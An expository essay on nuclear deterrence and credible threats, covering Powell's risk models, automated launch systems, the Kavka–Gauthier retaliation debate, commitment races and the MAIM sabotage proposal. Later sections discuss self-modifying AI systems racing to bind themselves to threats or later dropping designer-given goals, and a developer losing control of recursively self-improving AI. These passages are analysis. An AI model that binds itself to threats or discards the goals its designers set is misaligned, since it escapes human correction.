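Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, works out the largest risk a state should accept. Suppose it gains *w* if it prevails in a dispute, loses *s* if it backs down and loses *d* if the crisis ends in disaster. Prevailing at a risk *r* of disaster is worth on average

*w*(1 − *r*) − *dr*,

while backing down is worth −*s*. Running the risk is better as long as *r* is below

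*R* = (*w* + *s*)/(*w* + *d*).

*R* is Powell's measure of the state's resolve. If backing down means only missing the gain, *s* is 0, and the highest risk the state will tolerate is the stake divided by the sum of the stake and the loss from disaster. With a stake of 10 and a loss of 990, that is 10/1,000, or 1 percent. If backing down also brought a humiliation equivalent to a loss of 10, the state would accept a 2 percent risk.

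If the first state's rival has a stake of 30 and a potential loss of 970, the rival would accept a risk of war of up to 3 percent. Neither state would start a war on purpose, and both know this. But the rival can credibly take a step that exposes both of them to a 2 percent risk of war. If the step wins the dispute, the rival gains 10 on average (30 × 0.98 − 970 × 0.02). The first state would lose 10 on average by holding out, even if the rival later gave in, so it should yield at once.

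A state will run more risk if it has less to lose from disaster. In the example, a missile defense that cut the loss from 990 to 490 would raise the tolerable risk from 1 to 2 percent. Powell concluded that an American national missile defense would probably make a nuclear strike on the United States more likely, unless the defense were extremely effective, because Washington would press its interests harder in a crisis.

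### A contest in risk

In a longer crisis, the danger builds and each state has to decide when to quit, which is known as brinkmanship. Powell compares it to an auction in which states bid with risk, the highest bidder wins and everyone pays the second-highest bid. If one state would hold out until the risk reached 3 percent and the other until it reached 1 percent, the crisis ends at 1 percent, when the less determined state gives up, and both have run that risk. On average, out of a hundred such crises, the more determined state wins 99 and one ends in disaster.

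If both states know which of them is more resolved, there is no crisis. The less resolved state can't win and would be taking a risk for nothing, so it gives way at the start. Crises happen when each side thinks it is probably the more resolved. The longer neither yields, the more resolved each believes the other to be, until one decides that its chance of winning no longer justifies the danger.

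Uncertainty also leads states to quit well before the risk reaches the most they would accept. Suppose the state that would accept a 1 percent risk for certain victory is considering one last step that adds half a percent. The expected loss from that step is almost 5 and victory is worth 10, so the step makes sense only if the rival is about 50 percent likely to yield in response. In one of Powell's examples, each state thinks the other's resolve is equally likely to be above or below 10 percent. A state whose own resolve is 10 percent then runs a risk of only about 1.5 percent.

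The danger is greatest when states are least sure which of them is more resolved. If a state is nearly sure whether its rival is weak or strong, one of them soon backs down. Powell cites a 1986 result by Barry Nalebuff that when danger grows faster, states back down sooner, so the total risk they run stays the same.

The more resolved state doesn't always win. In Powell's 2003 model, a state holds out longer if its rival believes it is tough, and gives up sooner if it believes its rival is tough, so a state with modest resolve and a reputation for toughness can outlast a more resolved one. Powell's earlier paper, *Nuclear Brinkmanship with Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (1988), used a model in which the states move in sequence. It found that a state could become less likely to prevail as its resolve increased, and that reducing misperception could make a crisis less stable, which means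 better intelligence about a rival doesn't always make a crisis safer.

Critics object that real leaders avoid risk in nuclear crises, while the theory seems to need leaders who seek it. Powell replies that leaders in his model dislike raising the risk but dislike backing down more. He finds support in Trachtenberg's research on the Cuban missile crisis, although Trachtenberg had read the theory as requiring leaders who seek risk. Trachtenberg found that leading officials thought nuclear war could start without either side making a calculated decision to start it. They accepted some of that risk and deliberately used it to limit what the Soviets could do. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the same crisis as a game of chicken that unfolds over time, with both governments practicing brinkmanship.

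### Troops that raise the risk

A threatener needs a way to create risk that its opponent can see. One way is to station a tripwire force, which is too small to stop an invasion but placed where the invader would have to fight it. The Western garrison in West Berlin could not have held off the Soviet army, but an attack on the city would have killed American, British and French soldiers, making it much harder for their governments to stay out of the war. The garrison thus created a risk of nuclear war without anyone having to promise in advance to fight one over Berlin.

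Using more conventional force improves the odds of winning a battle but may also increase the risk of nuclear war. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, adds this trade-off to the earlier models. In this model, a challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to be the more resolved side. If extra force raises the nuclear risk more steeply, severe fighting becomes less likely and minor fighting more likely, a pattern known as the stability-instability paradox. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that to coerce a nuclear-armed opponent with conventional forces, a state needs, among other things, a limited operation that can succeed without escalating to a level the state wants to avoid.

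Shared risk can also weaken a threat. In *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance*, Schram (2025) points out that the possibility of nuclear escalation makes a conventional war worse for the defender as well as the attacker. A defender that would have fought for an ally before nuclear weapons existed may now prefer to abandon it, and may need a larger army before it is willing to fight.

In Schram's model, the chance of a nuclear accident depends on how long the fighting lasts, and evenly matched armies fight longest. If the chance of an accident is 4.8 percent when each side is equally likely to win, it falls to 1.8 percent when one side has a 90 percent chance of winning, with the same underlying rate of accidents. States therefore have a reason to strike hard and finish quickly. Schram thinks this helps explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian uprising of 1956 so forcefully,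 when most theories of the nuclear age would have predicted restraint.

### Delegation and doomsday machines

A government can also give someone else the power to fire. If local commanders are allowed to use nuclear weapons without asking, an enemy has to consider what a frightened officer would do in battle, as well as what the president would do. But that officer still has to choose to launch, and may refuse for the same reasons the president would.

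An automated system could carry out a threat without anyone having the chance to reconsider. Schelling imagined a "little black box" that might start a war on any given day until the other side complied. Johnson (2023) uses this thought experiment in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* to discuss automated launch systems. If the box has a one-in-a-thousand chance of starting a war each day, a target that expects to hold out for ten days is accepting a risk of about 1 percent, and so is the threatener.

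A doomsday machine, in the strict sense, is certain to start a war if the enemy crosses a red line, and otherwise does nothing. If it worked perfectly and everyone knew about it, the threat would be completely credible because its owner could not back down. It would never have to fire at an enemy that understood it. But if two rivals each built one, and the conditions they set could not both be met, war would follow and neither government could stop it.

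The Soviet system Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was closer to delegation. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, operators first had to activate the system. It then used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one, it checked its communications link to the leadership. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to a lower-level official in a protected bunker. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that in most accounts the system also fired communication rockets to transmit the launch order to commanders. Experts disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

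The official in the bunker could have refused to act. But an American planner who hoped to escape retaliation by killing the Soviet leadership would have been relying on the restraint of someone whose country had just suffered a nuclear attack.

The planner could take this into account only if they knew about Perimeter, which the Soviet government did not announce during the Cold War. Suppose Washington thought the Soviets were 60 percent likely to retaliate after such a strike, and Perimeter raised the true figure to 95 percent. Washington would still have based its decision on 60 percent. A secret device adds the danger of a malfunction and deters nobody, a mistake that the film *Dr. Strangelove* satirizes. Perimeter could still have been useful in secret, because leaders who trusted it could wait to see whether a warning was real, knowing that retaliation did not depend on their survival.

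Announcing a machine doesn't prove it exists. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, note that a state would be unlikely to share the source code, since an enemy might find a weakness in it. A state could gain the benefits of automation without the danger by pretending to have automated, so the claim of automation can itself be a bluff. Even a target that has seen the machine may suspect its owner has kept an off switch. Schwartz and Horowitz think people would be more likely to believe the claim if it came from a government that was losing a war or was known to distrust its own generals.

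### Would an automated threat work better?

Schwartz and Horowitz tested this with three survey experiments in Britain. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain has promised to defend. Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version Putin keeps control of the decision, while in the other an AI system will launch automatically if Russian early-warning systems detect a NATO missile launch or strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

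In the first two experiments, members of the public each received one version. The third had a small sample of members of Parliament, so each received both versions, in random order.

| Effect of automating the threat | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO intervenes | Up 12.3 points | Up | No clear change, about 39% in both versions |
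| Support for intervening | Down | Down, but possibly by chance | Down about 9 points |
| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Up over 13 points | Up | No clear change |

In the first experiment, the share strongly opposed to intervening rose from 10.9 to 20 percent. The second experiment used milder wording that left out the statement that a computer would make the final decision.

Changes in belief did not always match changes in willingness to intervene. Automation made the public believe the threat more, but clearly reduced willingness to intervene only in the first public sample. Legislators became less willing to intervene even though they did not believe the threat more. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that legislators may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, or may have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters if the threat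 was unprecedented. Seeing both versions may also have encouraged legislators to treat the difference as important.

The legislators' estimate of 39 percent is hard to reconcile with the formula for tolerable risk. Anyone who gave that figure and still wanted to intervene would have to value defending Estonia at almost two thirds of the harm from a nuclear strike. Some may have valued the alliance that highly. More likely, people answering a survey treat such numbers differently than they would in a crisis.

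In the first experiment, automation raised the expected chance of a nuclear strike by about the same amount whether or not NATO intervened. It therefore did not increase the difference between the two chances, which is Myerson's measure of deterrent value. Schwartz and Horowitz argue that fear of an accident might itself make a target back down. That makes sense only if backing down ends the crisis and Russia turns the system off.

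### False alarms

The fear of accidents has a basis in history. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that this was a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Perimeter, as usually described, would not have reacted to this error, because it waited for explosions on the ground and a break in communications. The system in the Estonian scenario would launch on a warning alone, so a false alarm like the one in 1983 could trigger it.

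Machine learning may not solve this problem. Horowitz notes that developers would have to train a warning system on simulated attacks, because there are almost no real ones. An adversary or a third party might also feed it false signals. Keeping a human in charge helps only if that person is willing to overrule the machine, and people who trust a system tend to stop checking it.

The longer a machine stays on, the more likely it is to launch by mistake. A machine with a 1 percent chance per year of doing so would add a risk of about 0.04 percent during a two-week crisis, but almost 10 percent over ten years. A government might therefore activate it only in a crisis, although that is when unusual aircraft movements and missile tests are most likely to cause an error.

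### Appearing mad

A leader who can't remove human choice from a threat may try to look unpredictable instead. In his 1959 lecture, Ellsberg listed appearing irrational as one way a blackmailer could make a threat plausible. The idea later became known as the madman strategy because of Richard Nixon, who wanted North Vietnam to think he might do anything to end the war. In October 1969 Nixon secretly put American nuclear forces on alert to alarm Moscow, but won no visible concession.

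Looking mad makes a leader's threats easier to believe, but it also makes it harder to believe his promise not to attack a target that complies. Suppose a target thinks that a sane leader would attack with probability 10 percent if it defies him and never if it complies. It thinks that a madman would attack with probability 40 percent if it defies him and 35 percent if it complies. Complying then reduces the chance of attack by 10 percentage points if the leader seems sane, but by only 5 if he seems mad.

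In *Revisiting the Madman Theory* (2019), the political scientist Roseanne McManus distinguishes mad leaders who weigh consequences but have extreme goals from those who don't weigh consequences at all. She argues that a leader gains most from appearing to have extreme preferences on a single issue. This fits the risk formula, since a leader who cares enormously about one territory has a large stake there and will accept more danger, but has no reason to attack a rival that gives way over it. Her statistical study *Crazy Like a Fox?* (2021) found that a reputation for madness hurt general deterrence and sometimes hurt leaders in crises too, though it could help them in some circumstances.

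### Do nuclear threats work beyond self-defense?

Sechser and Fuhrmann doubt that any of these methods makes nuclear weapons useful for taking things from others. In *Standoffs*, a chapter of their book on nuclear coercion, they argue that a coercer must be able either to push its opponent aside or to hurt it until it gives in. Nuclear weapons are little use for seizing territory, and threats to use them as punishment are hard to believe. Skeptics point to the Kargil War of 1999, when Pakistan sent troops into Indian-controlled Kashmir, hoping its nuclear weapons would make India accept the result. India fought back, and the attempt failed.

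Matthew Kroenig disagrees. In a 2013 study of 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises, he found that the state with the larger arsenal was more likely to get its way. He accepts that crises are contests in risk-taking, but argues that a state with nuclear superiority expects to suffer less in a war and will therefore take more risk. If superiority cut the loss in a disaster from 990 to 490, it would double the tolerable risk, just as missile defense would.

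The two findings are partly compatible. Many of the threats in Sechser and Fuhrmann's comparison targeted states without nuclear weapons, while Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other and counted successful defense as a win. A larger arsenal could help a state defend what it has but do little to make its demands succeed. But states with larger arsenals also tend to have stronger armies and economies, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the weapons.

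The war in Ukraine has not settled the question, because nobody can observe how much more Western governments would have done to help Ukraine without Russia's nuclear threats. The threats may have discouraged NATO from intervening directly, and at one point American intelligence put the chance of Russian nuclear use as high as 50 percent if Russia's lines in southern Ukraine collapsed. Western governments nevertheless continued to arm Ukraine.

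### Pledges to keep humans in control

Horowitz says that France, the United Kingdom, the United States and China have all promised to keep AI out of key nuclear decisions. As evidence, he cites a joint paper on responsible nuclear practices that the first three submitted to a treaty conference in 2022, and a November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans should control nuclear weapons. Russia had made no such pledge when Schwartz and Horowitz published their experiments in January 2026. In August 2026 they described the American-Chinese understanding as informal and called for more nuclear states to join a binding treaty and write a ban on such uses of AI into their own laws.

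They concede that checking compliance would be extremely difficult, if not impossible. This matters less when a state wants an automated launch system for coercion, because it would have to tell its rivals about the system to frighten them, and so would openly break its pledge. But a state that wanted the system for defense, because it feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack, could secretly build another Perimeter.

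## Is it rational to carry out a threat that has failed?

A doomsday machine retaliates automatically, so nobody has to choose to retaliate after an attack. A government that keeps the choice must decide, once attacked, whether to cause harm that can no longer prevent anything. By backward induction it will hold back, and its rival can foresee this. Some philosophers dispute this reasoning, arguing that a government with good reason to commit itself to retaliating also has good reason to retaliate. If they are right, a threat could be credible simply because the threatener is rational.

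Suppose a defender would lose 100 if attacked and 20 more if it then retaliated. Its rival can tell whether it intends to retaliate, and attacks with probability 0.05 if it does and 0.5 if it does not. The defender loses 6 on average with the intention (0.05 × 120) and 50 without it (0.5 × 100), so it should want to have the intention. But if the attack comes, it loses 120 by retaliating and only 100 by holding back.

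### Right to intend, wrong to do

The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised the moral version of this problem. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a superpower that can prevent a nuclear attack only by threatening to answer it. Retaliation would punish the leaders responsible, but it would also kill many millions of innocent people and might create enough fallout to destroy the human race. Kavka called such a case a special deterrent situation and gave it four conditions:

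- The defender probably has to intend to harm innocent people in order to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act.
- The intention would very probably prevent that act.
- Both harms are very large, and retaliation would do about as much harm as the original act, or less.
- Once the act had happened, the defender would have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

The first condition excludes cases where a bluff would work. Kavka admitted that bluffing is usually promising, so few real situations qualify. The superpower in his example fears that leaks or spies would expose a bluff.

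Kavka assumed that when enormous harm and injustice are at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, as long as they run little risk of doing something inherently evil. It follows that the defender should form the intention to retaliate, even though retaliating would be wrong. This contradicts a principle most moralists take for granted, that it is wrong to intend what one knows to be wrong. For example, a man who intends to kill his neighbor at the next insult is nearly as bad as a murderer, even if the insult never comes. Kavka replied that most intentions matter only because of the acts they lead to, but a deterrent intention also affects what someone else does, and if it succeeds, the intended act never happens.

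Someone who sees conclusive reasons not to retaliate, but is still disposed to do it, is either not fully moral or not fully rational. A fully moral and rational defender therefore cannot form the intention to retaliate and is, in Kavka's phrase, "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". To do the right thing, the defender would have to become a worse person, perhaps through re-education that taught them to value revenge above innocent lives. Kavka compared this to handing the decision to a vengeful officer or a machine, except that the defender hands it to a future self.

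Other philosophers kept the principle and condemned the threat. James Sterba pointed out that a gunman who demands your money also hopes not to shoot and probably won't have to, yet his intention is clearly wrong. In his later book *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, Kavka answered that the gunman is not preventing any injustice. If the victim had stolen the money, and the gunman needed it back for an emergency operation to save his child's life, it would be much less obvious that he should not make the threat.

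Carrying out a failed threat can be immoral without being irrational. A defender that wants revenge and cares nothing for foreign civilians may have no reason of its own to hold back, even though retaliating would be monstrous, and this makes its threat credible. The puzzle about rationality arises only for a defender that would regret carrying out its threat.

### The toxin puzzle

Can such a defender decide to have the intention? *The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) explores this question with a case that involves no enemy or threat. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A reliable brain scanner will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning. You are free to change your mind after that.

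You would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking will bring you only the illness. You can foresee this at midnight, so it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to drink. Planning to change your mind does not help, because someone with that plan does not intend to drink. The contract also forbids outside incentives, such as hiring a hitman to kill you if you don't drink.

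Kavka concluded that people cannot form an intention just by telling themselves to. Intentions depend on reasons for doing the intended act, much as beliefs depend on evidence, and a reward for having the intention is not a reason to do the act. To make its threat sincere, a defender in the same position has to change what it will gain or lose by retaliating, or put someone with different values in charge, because willpower is not enough.

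### Gauthier's argument and its critics

David Gauthier drew the opposite conclusion in *Deterrence, Maximization, and Rationality* (1984). As MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, reconstructs it, the core of his argument has three steps:

1. Forming the intention to retaliate serves the defender's aims better than any alternative, so it is rational to form it.
2. Nobody can rationally intend to do something irrational.
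3. Retaliation must therefore be rational for a defender that formed the intention rationally, as long as nothing has changed except that deterrence has failed.

Kavka accepted something close to the second step, but he argued that because retaliating would be irrational, a rational defender could not form the intention to retaliate. Gauthier started from the claim that the intention is rational. He thought rational agents should choose the disposition that serves them best and then act on it, without judging each act separately. In the example, a defender that reasons this way loses 6 on average, while one that judges each act separately loses 50.

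MacIntosh notes that the argument looks like wishful thinking. The defender would benefit if retaliation were rational, but that doesn't make it rational. Gauthier could answer that rationality, unlike truth, depends on what serves the agent's aims. Even then, it is unclear why a useful intention should make a harmful act rational.

In *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, David Lewis (1984) argued that forming an intention to retaliate and later retaliating are different acts, so one can be right and the other wrong. Gauthier had said that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy must accept the actions it requires, but Lewis saw no inconsistency in accepting the policy and rejecting the actions. He did find it sad that rightly forming the intention might later cause someone to retaliate wrongly. Lewis also considered how a rational person could acquire the intention. They might implant in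 themselves a desire to retaliate, but acting on it would satisfy that one desire without serving their desires as a whole.

Another objection, which MacIntosh credits to Mark Vorobej, accepts Gauthier's idea of choosing among dispositions. The disposition to retaliate is the most useful one before the attack, but afterwards there is nothing left to deter, so the defender should switch to the disposition to hold back, which is now more useful. Gauthier would reply that the defender already took the possibility of failure into account and should not count it twice. But the average loss of 6 combined a 95 percent chance of peace with a 5 percent chance of losing 120. After the attack, the chance of peace is gone, and the defender is choosing between losing 120 by retaliating and losing 100 by holding back.

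MacIntosh concludes that Gauthier's argument fails on its own terms, but he still thinks retaliation can be rational for another reason. If coming to prefer retaliation would serve the defender's present preferences, the defender should change its preferences, and it will then want to retaliate if the threat fails. This is close to Kavka's self-corruption, except that MacIntosh thinks rationality requires the change.

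### What Gauthier took back

Ten years later, in *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) withdrew much of his defense of deterrence because he had come to see a difference between threats and assurances. Suppose two farmers would each gain by harvesting together, and the one whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida. He gets his neighbor's help by sincerely promising to return it. When he keeps his promise, he is still better off than if he had promised nothing and harvested alone.

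A threat, unlike an assurance, only has to be carried out if it has failed. Suppose two farmers maintain a lane together, and one threatens to let it fall apart if the other stops helping. If the other stops anyway, carrying out the threat leaves the first farmer with no usable lane. He would have been better off making no threat and maintaining the lane by himself.

Gauthier's new test was whether honoring a commitment leaves the agent better off than if it had made none. Drinking Kavka's toxin passes, because a million dollars and a day's illness are better than neither. Carrying out a single failed threat normally does not pass, but it can if the threat is part of a policy. For example, if a firm had no policy of fighting back, ten rivals might each cut prices and cost it 10 apiece. With the policy, only one does, and the firm loses 10 from the price cut and 20 from fighting. It has lost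 30 instead of 100, so Gauthier thinks it should fight, even if it has no future rivals to deter.

But the policy cannot include what Gauthier called an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring disaster on the threatener if it failed. No benefits from earlier threats could make up for that, so a rational agent would not carry out such a threat and could not sincerely make it. Gauthier thus gave up on the kind of case that had started the debate. Vorobej's objection also seems to apply to the policies Gauthier still defended. The firm has already benefited from deterring nine rivals, and it would lose 10 by declining to fight the tenth, compared with 30 by fighting. MacIntosh, in *Assuring, Threatening, a Fully Maximizing Theory of Practical Rationality*, later found problems with both of Gauthier's theories.

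Edward McClennen developed a related idea, resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and then follows it because they adopted it. A sophisticated chooser, by contrast, predicts what they will want later and adopts only plans they will actually follow. Ulysses is sophisticated when he has his crew tie him to the mast before they reach the Sirens. If he were resolute, he would sail past without the rope. Resolute choice is easiest to defend when the person who has to act has also gained from being resolute, as the toxin drinker has. A defender whose threat has failed has gained nothing, and carrying out the threat will only add to its losses.

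### Would anyone know that retaliation was useless?

Lewis thought the puzzle had little to do with real nuclear deterrence, because it requires someone to know that retaliation would be pointless. After a large nuclear attack, a commander would not know how much of the country was left, whether the enemy had more missiles to fire, or which way the wind was blowing. A counterattack might destroy the enemy's remaining missiles or stop the war, but it might also provoke another strike. Lewis thought retaliating could be the best gamble available.

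The defender therefore needs to intend only the retaliation that would be right at the time. Lewis thought this would provide "deterrence galore" with arsenals as large as those of the Cold War, since even a strike aimed only at missiles would do terrible damage. Kavka and Anthony Kenny objected that the defender must still have a background intention to answer an all-out attack in kind. Lewis replied that nobody could recognize an all-out attack while it was happening.

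His answer works best for a country defending itself. A state that retaliates on behalf of an ally may know that its own cities are intact and that retaliating will put them at risk. Lewis himself said that credibility was no worry if the United States limited what it used nuclear weapons to deter.

### Programs that read each other

Kavka and Gauthier both assume that the other side can detect a real intention. Moshe Tennenholtz made this assumption exact in *Program Equilibrium* (2004), where each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's program before acting. Suppose two players can each cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. In an ordinary one-round game, both defect. But suppose each submits this program:

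*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

Both programs then cooperate. If a player switches to any other program, the opponent's program defects and the player gets at most 1, so neither player wants to switch. The program also determines what happens if the threat to defect fails, because the player who wrote it can't decide again at that point.

The rule is fragile because two programs that differ by a comma will defect against each other, even if their programmers wanted the same thing. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will, whatever its exact text.

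*A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010), by Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet, covers two-player games in which the players can make their commitments depend on each other's. It shows that any feasible outcome can be an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. In the entry game, the competitor can secure 1 by staying out, and the chain can secure 2 by accommodating. The possible equilibria therefore include the competitor staying out (1 for it and 5 for the chain), a shared market (2 each), and any lottery between them.

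The theorem does not determine which of these outcomes will occur, so making threats perfectly credible does not settle who will give way. The chain would like to commit to fighting any entrant, and the competitor would like to commit to entering whatever the chain does. If both commit without first reading the other's commitment, the competitor enters, the chain fights and both get 0.

### Refusing to give in

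A target might use the same power to make itself not worth threatening. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, supports this. They treat a decision as the output of a procedure that a good predictor of the agent also works through in advance. In their theory, the agent should ask what would follow if the procedure gave a certain answer everywhere, including in the predictor's forecast.

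In one of their examples, a blackmailer has information whose release would cost her and her victim $1 million each. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim pays her $1,000, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she expects payment. Once it is running, a victim who considers only the consequences from then on will pay, since $1,000 is much less than $1 million. But a victim who follows functional decision theory would refuse, so the blackmailer will never start the program.

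Refusing to pay works only because the blackmailer foresees it. If she threatened everyone, refusing would cost $1 million and paying $1,000. Suppose instead that she threatens only those she expects to pay, and that she recognizes 99 percent of payers but mistakes 1 percent of refusers for payers. A refuser then loses $10,000 on average and a payer $990, so paying is better. Refusing is better only if she mistakes fewer than about one in a thousand refusers for payers.

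Her incentives offer some protection because each refusal costs her $1 million. With that error rate, she would lose money on average if more than about 9 percent of potential victims were refusers. But a blackmailer who could carry out her threat cheaply would have less reason to be careful.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz objected in a 2018 review that a person already facing blackmail does better by paying. This is Vorobej's objection applied to the target of a threat instead of the threatener. Defenders of the theory answer that people who would pay are blackmailed more often, which is true when blackmailers are good at predicting who would pay.

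The theory does not always favor targets, either. In the deterrence example, a defender whose rival can read its decision procedure loses 6 on average if the procedure includes retaliation and 50 if it does not, so by the same reasoning the defender should carry out its threat. If the threatener commits to carrying out its threat and the target commits to ignoring it, the threat fails and both suffer.

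### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, described how things could go badly for two such parties. The paper is about advanced AI systems that could modify themselves, but the problem can arise among any agents that care only about the consequences of their present options, and not about whether someone created those options maliciously. Such an agent gives in if it learns that its rival has already bound itself to a demand. Each agent therefore has a reason to bind itself first, before it learns anything about the other.

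Suppose two parties are dividing 10, and a clash of commitments would force both to carry out threats that cost them 20 each.

| | B waits | B binds itself |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 5 each | A gets 2, B gets 8 |
| A binds itself | A gets 8, B gets 2 | Each loses 20 |

If A thinks B will bind itself with probability *p*, A gets 8 − 28*p* on average by binding itself and 5 − 3*p* by waiting, so binding is better if *p* is below 0.12. If each thinks the other is only 10 percent likely to bind itself, both will do so and each will lose 20. A party that hurries also knows less about what the other wants. Even if each demands only what it thinks fair, their demands may add up to more than 10.

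A waiting period before commitments take effect would let both sides see a clash coming, but each would want the other to withdraw. Yudkowsky has suggested another partial remedy, which is to refuse unfair demands only some of the time. If B thinks 5 is fair and A demands 6, B can accept with probability 0.8. A then gets 4.8 on average and gains nothing by demanding more than 5, and most negotiations still end in a deal. B must still carry out its threat one time in five.

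*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an online essay about artificial superintelligence (ASI), originally argued that an agent could escape the pressure by making its own commitment before simulating its rival. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in that argument, but still hoped the proposal could keep a small overlap between two commitments from escalating to disaster.

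### Making failed threats less harmful

If some threats are going to fail, the parties may still be able to reduce the damage. Tobias Baumann proposed in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018) that the designers of an AI system could give it an extra goal that matters to nobody else. For example, the system might care as much about preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere of a particular size as about protecting human lives. A threatener could then get what it wanted by threatening to make the sphere, and if the system refused, the result would be a harmless piece of metal.

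A surrogate goal need not make threats rarer or less successful. If a system receives 100 threats and gives in to 90, it can go on doing so, but when the other 10 are carried out, they now produce spheres instead of deaths. The system must give in to threats against the surrogate about as often as it would have given in to the original ones, because threateners will go back to threatening people if it gives in less often and will make more threats if it gives in more often.

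Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed a more general version in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. It is safe if this holds however the parties' representatives would have played the original game. Suppose the two parties dividing 10 leave the bargaining to representatives. They could agree in advance that each side will lose 5 in a clash instead of 20, and tell the representatives to bargain exactly as if each would still lose 20. Clashes would be no more frequent and would do a quarter of the damage, so both sides could accept the agreement without knowing how likely a clash was.

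These schemes depend on instructions that the other side can verify and that will last. A representative who secretly knows that a clash would mean a loss of only 5 has a reason to demand more. A threatener may doubt that anyone cares about a platinum sphere, and an AI system that can modify itself may later drop the goal. The system could also face more threats and give in more often, because someone who would hesitate to kill, from conscience or fear of punishment, may be willing to make a sphere. Finally, there may be many ways to replace a harmful clash with a milder one, and if some favor one side, the parties will have to bargain over which to adopt.

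## Would a threat to sabotage a rival's AI project be believed?

If a nuclear threat fails to deter an attack, the state that made it gains nothing by carrying it out, because the attack has already happened. But sabotaging a rival's unfinished AI project may still prevent what the saboteur fears. This difference affects how believable threats would be under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which either superpower could suffer a nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker.

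### The proposal

*Superintelligence Strategy* is about what would happen if one state alone had superintelligence, meaning AI that is far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate and defend the argument in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They expect such a state to develop new weapons faster than anyone could respond, and perhaps to find a way to disarm its nuclear rivals. It would then have a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that even nuclear-armed states could no longer resist effectively. They say an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

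Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a lead is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A small lead could then become a very large one within months. The developer might also lose control of the resulting AI, so even its allies would have reason to worry.

They also argue that AI projects are easy to attack. The most advanced projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centers too large and hot to hide easily underground. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the best chips come from a fragile supply chain. Rivals with both a strong motive and the means will threaten sabotage.

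The responses form a ladder that starts with espionage, moves up through covert cyberattacks and ends with physical strikes on data centers. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, extends it to nuclear strikes and thinks that China would be much less likely to use the higher rungs than the lower ones. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur, but notes that the roles could be reversed.)

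Nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, as AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out. In the entry game, the chain store had no reason to fight once the competitor had entered. Under MAIM, the threatener would act before its rival succeeds. Backward induction no longer shows that the threat is empty, because the threatener may still gain by carrying it out. If the threatener's leaders really expect a rival's success to leave them helpless, their announcement is what Schelling called a warning.

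### A forecast and a recommendation

MAIM is partly a forecast that no state will manage to develop superintelligence alone, because others will sabotage its project or threaten to. It is also advice on how to make this situation more stable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree on which acts would provoke sabotage, set out the steps of escalation, let each other verify what they are building, and avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals become alarmed.

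In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney complained that the original paper blurred its forecast with its advice, and a defender of the proposal conceded in the comments that it could have been clearer. Evidence for the forecast isn't necessarily evidence for the advice. Even if states were certain to sabotage each other, the result might be a war that a wiser policy would have avoided. The advice could also be good if the forecast is wrong, since two governments that would never have thought of sabotage might use the threat of it to enforce a useful agreement.

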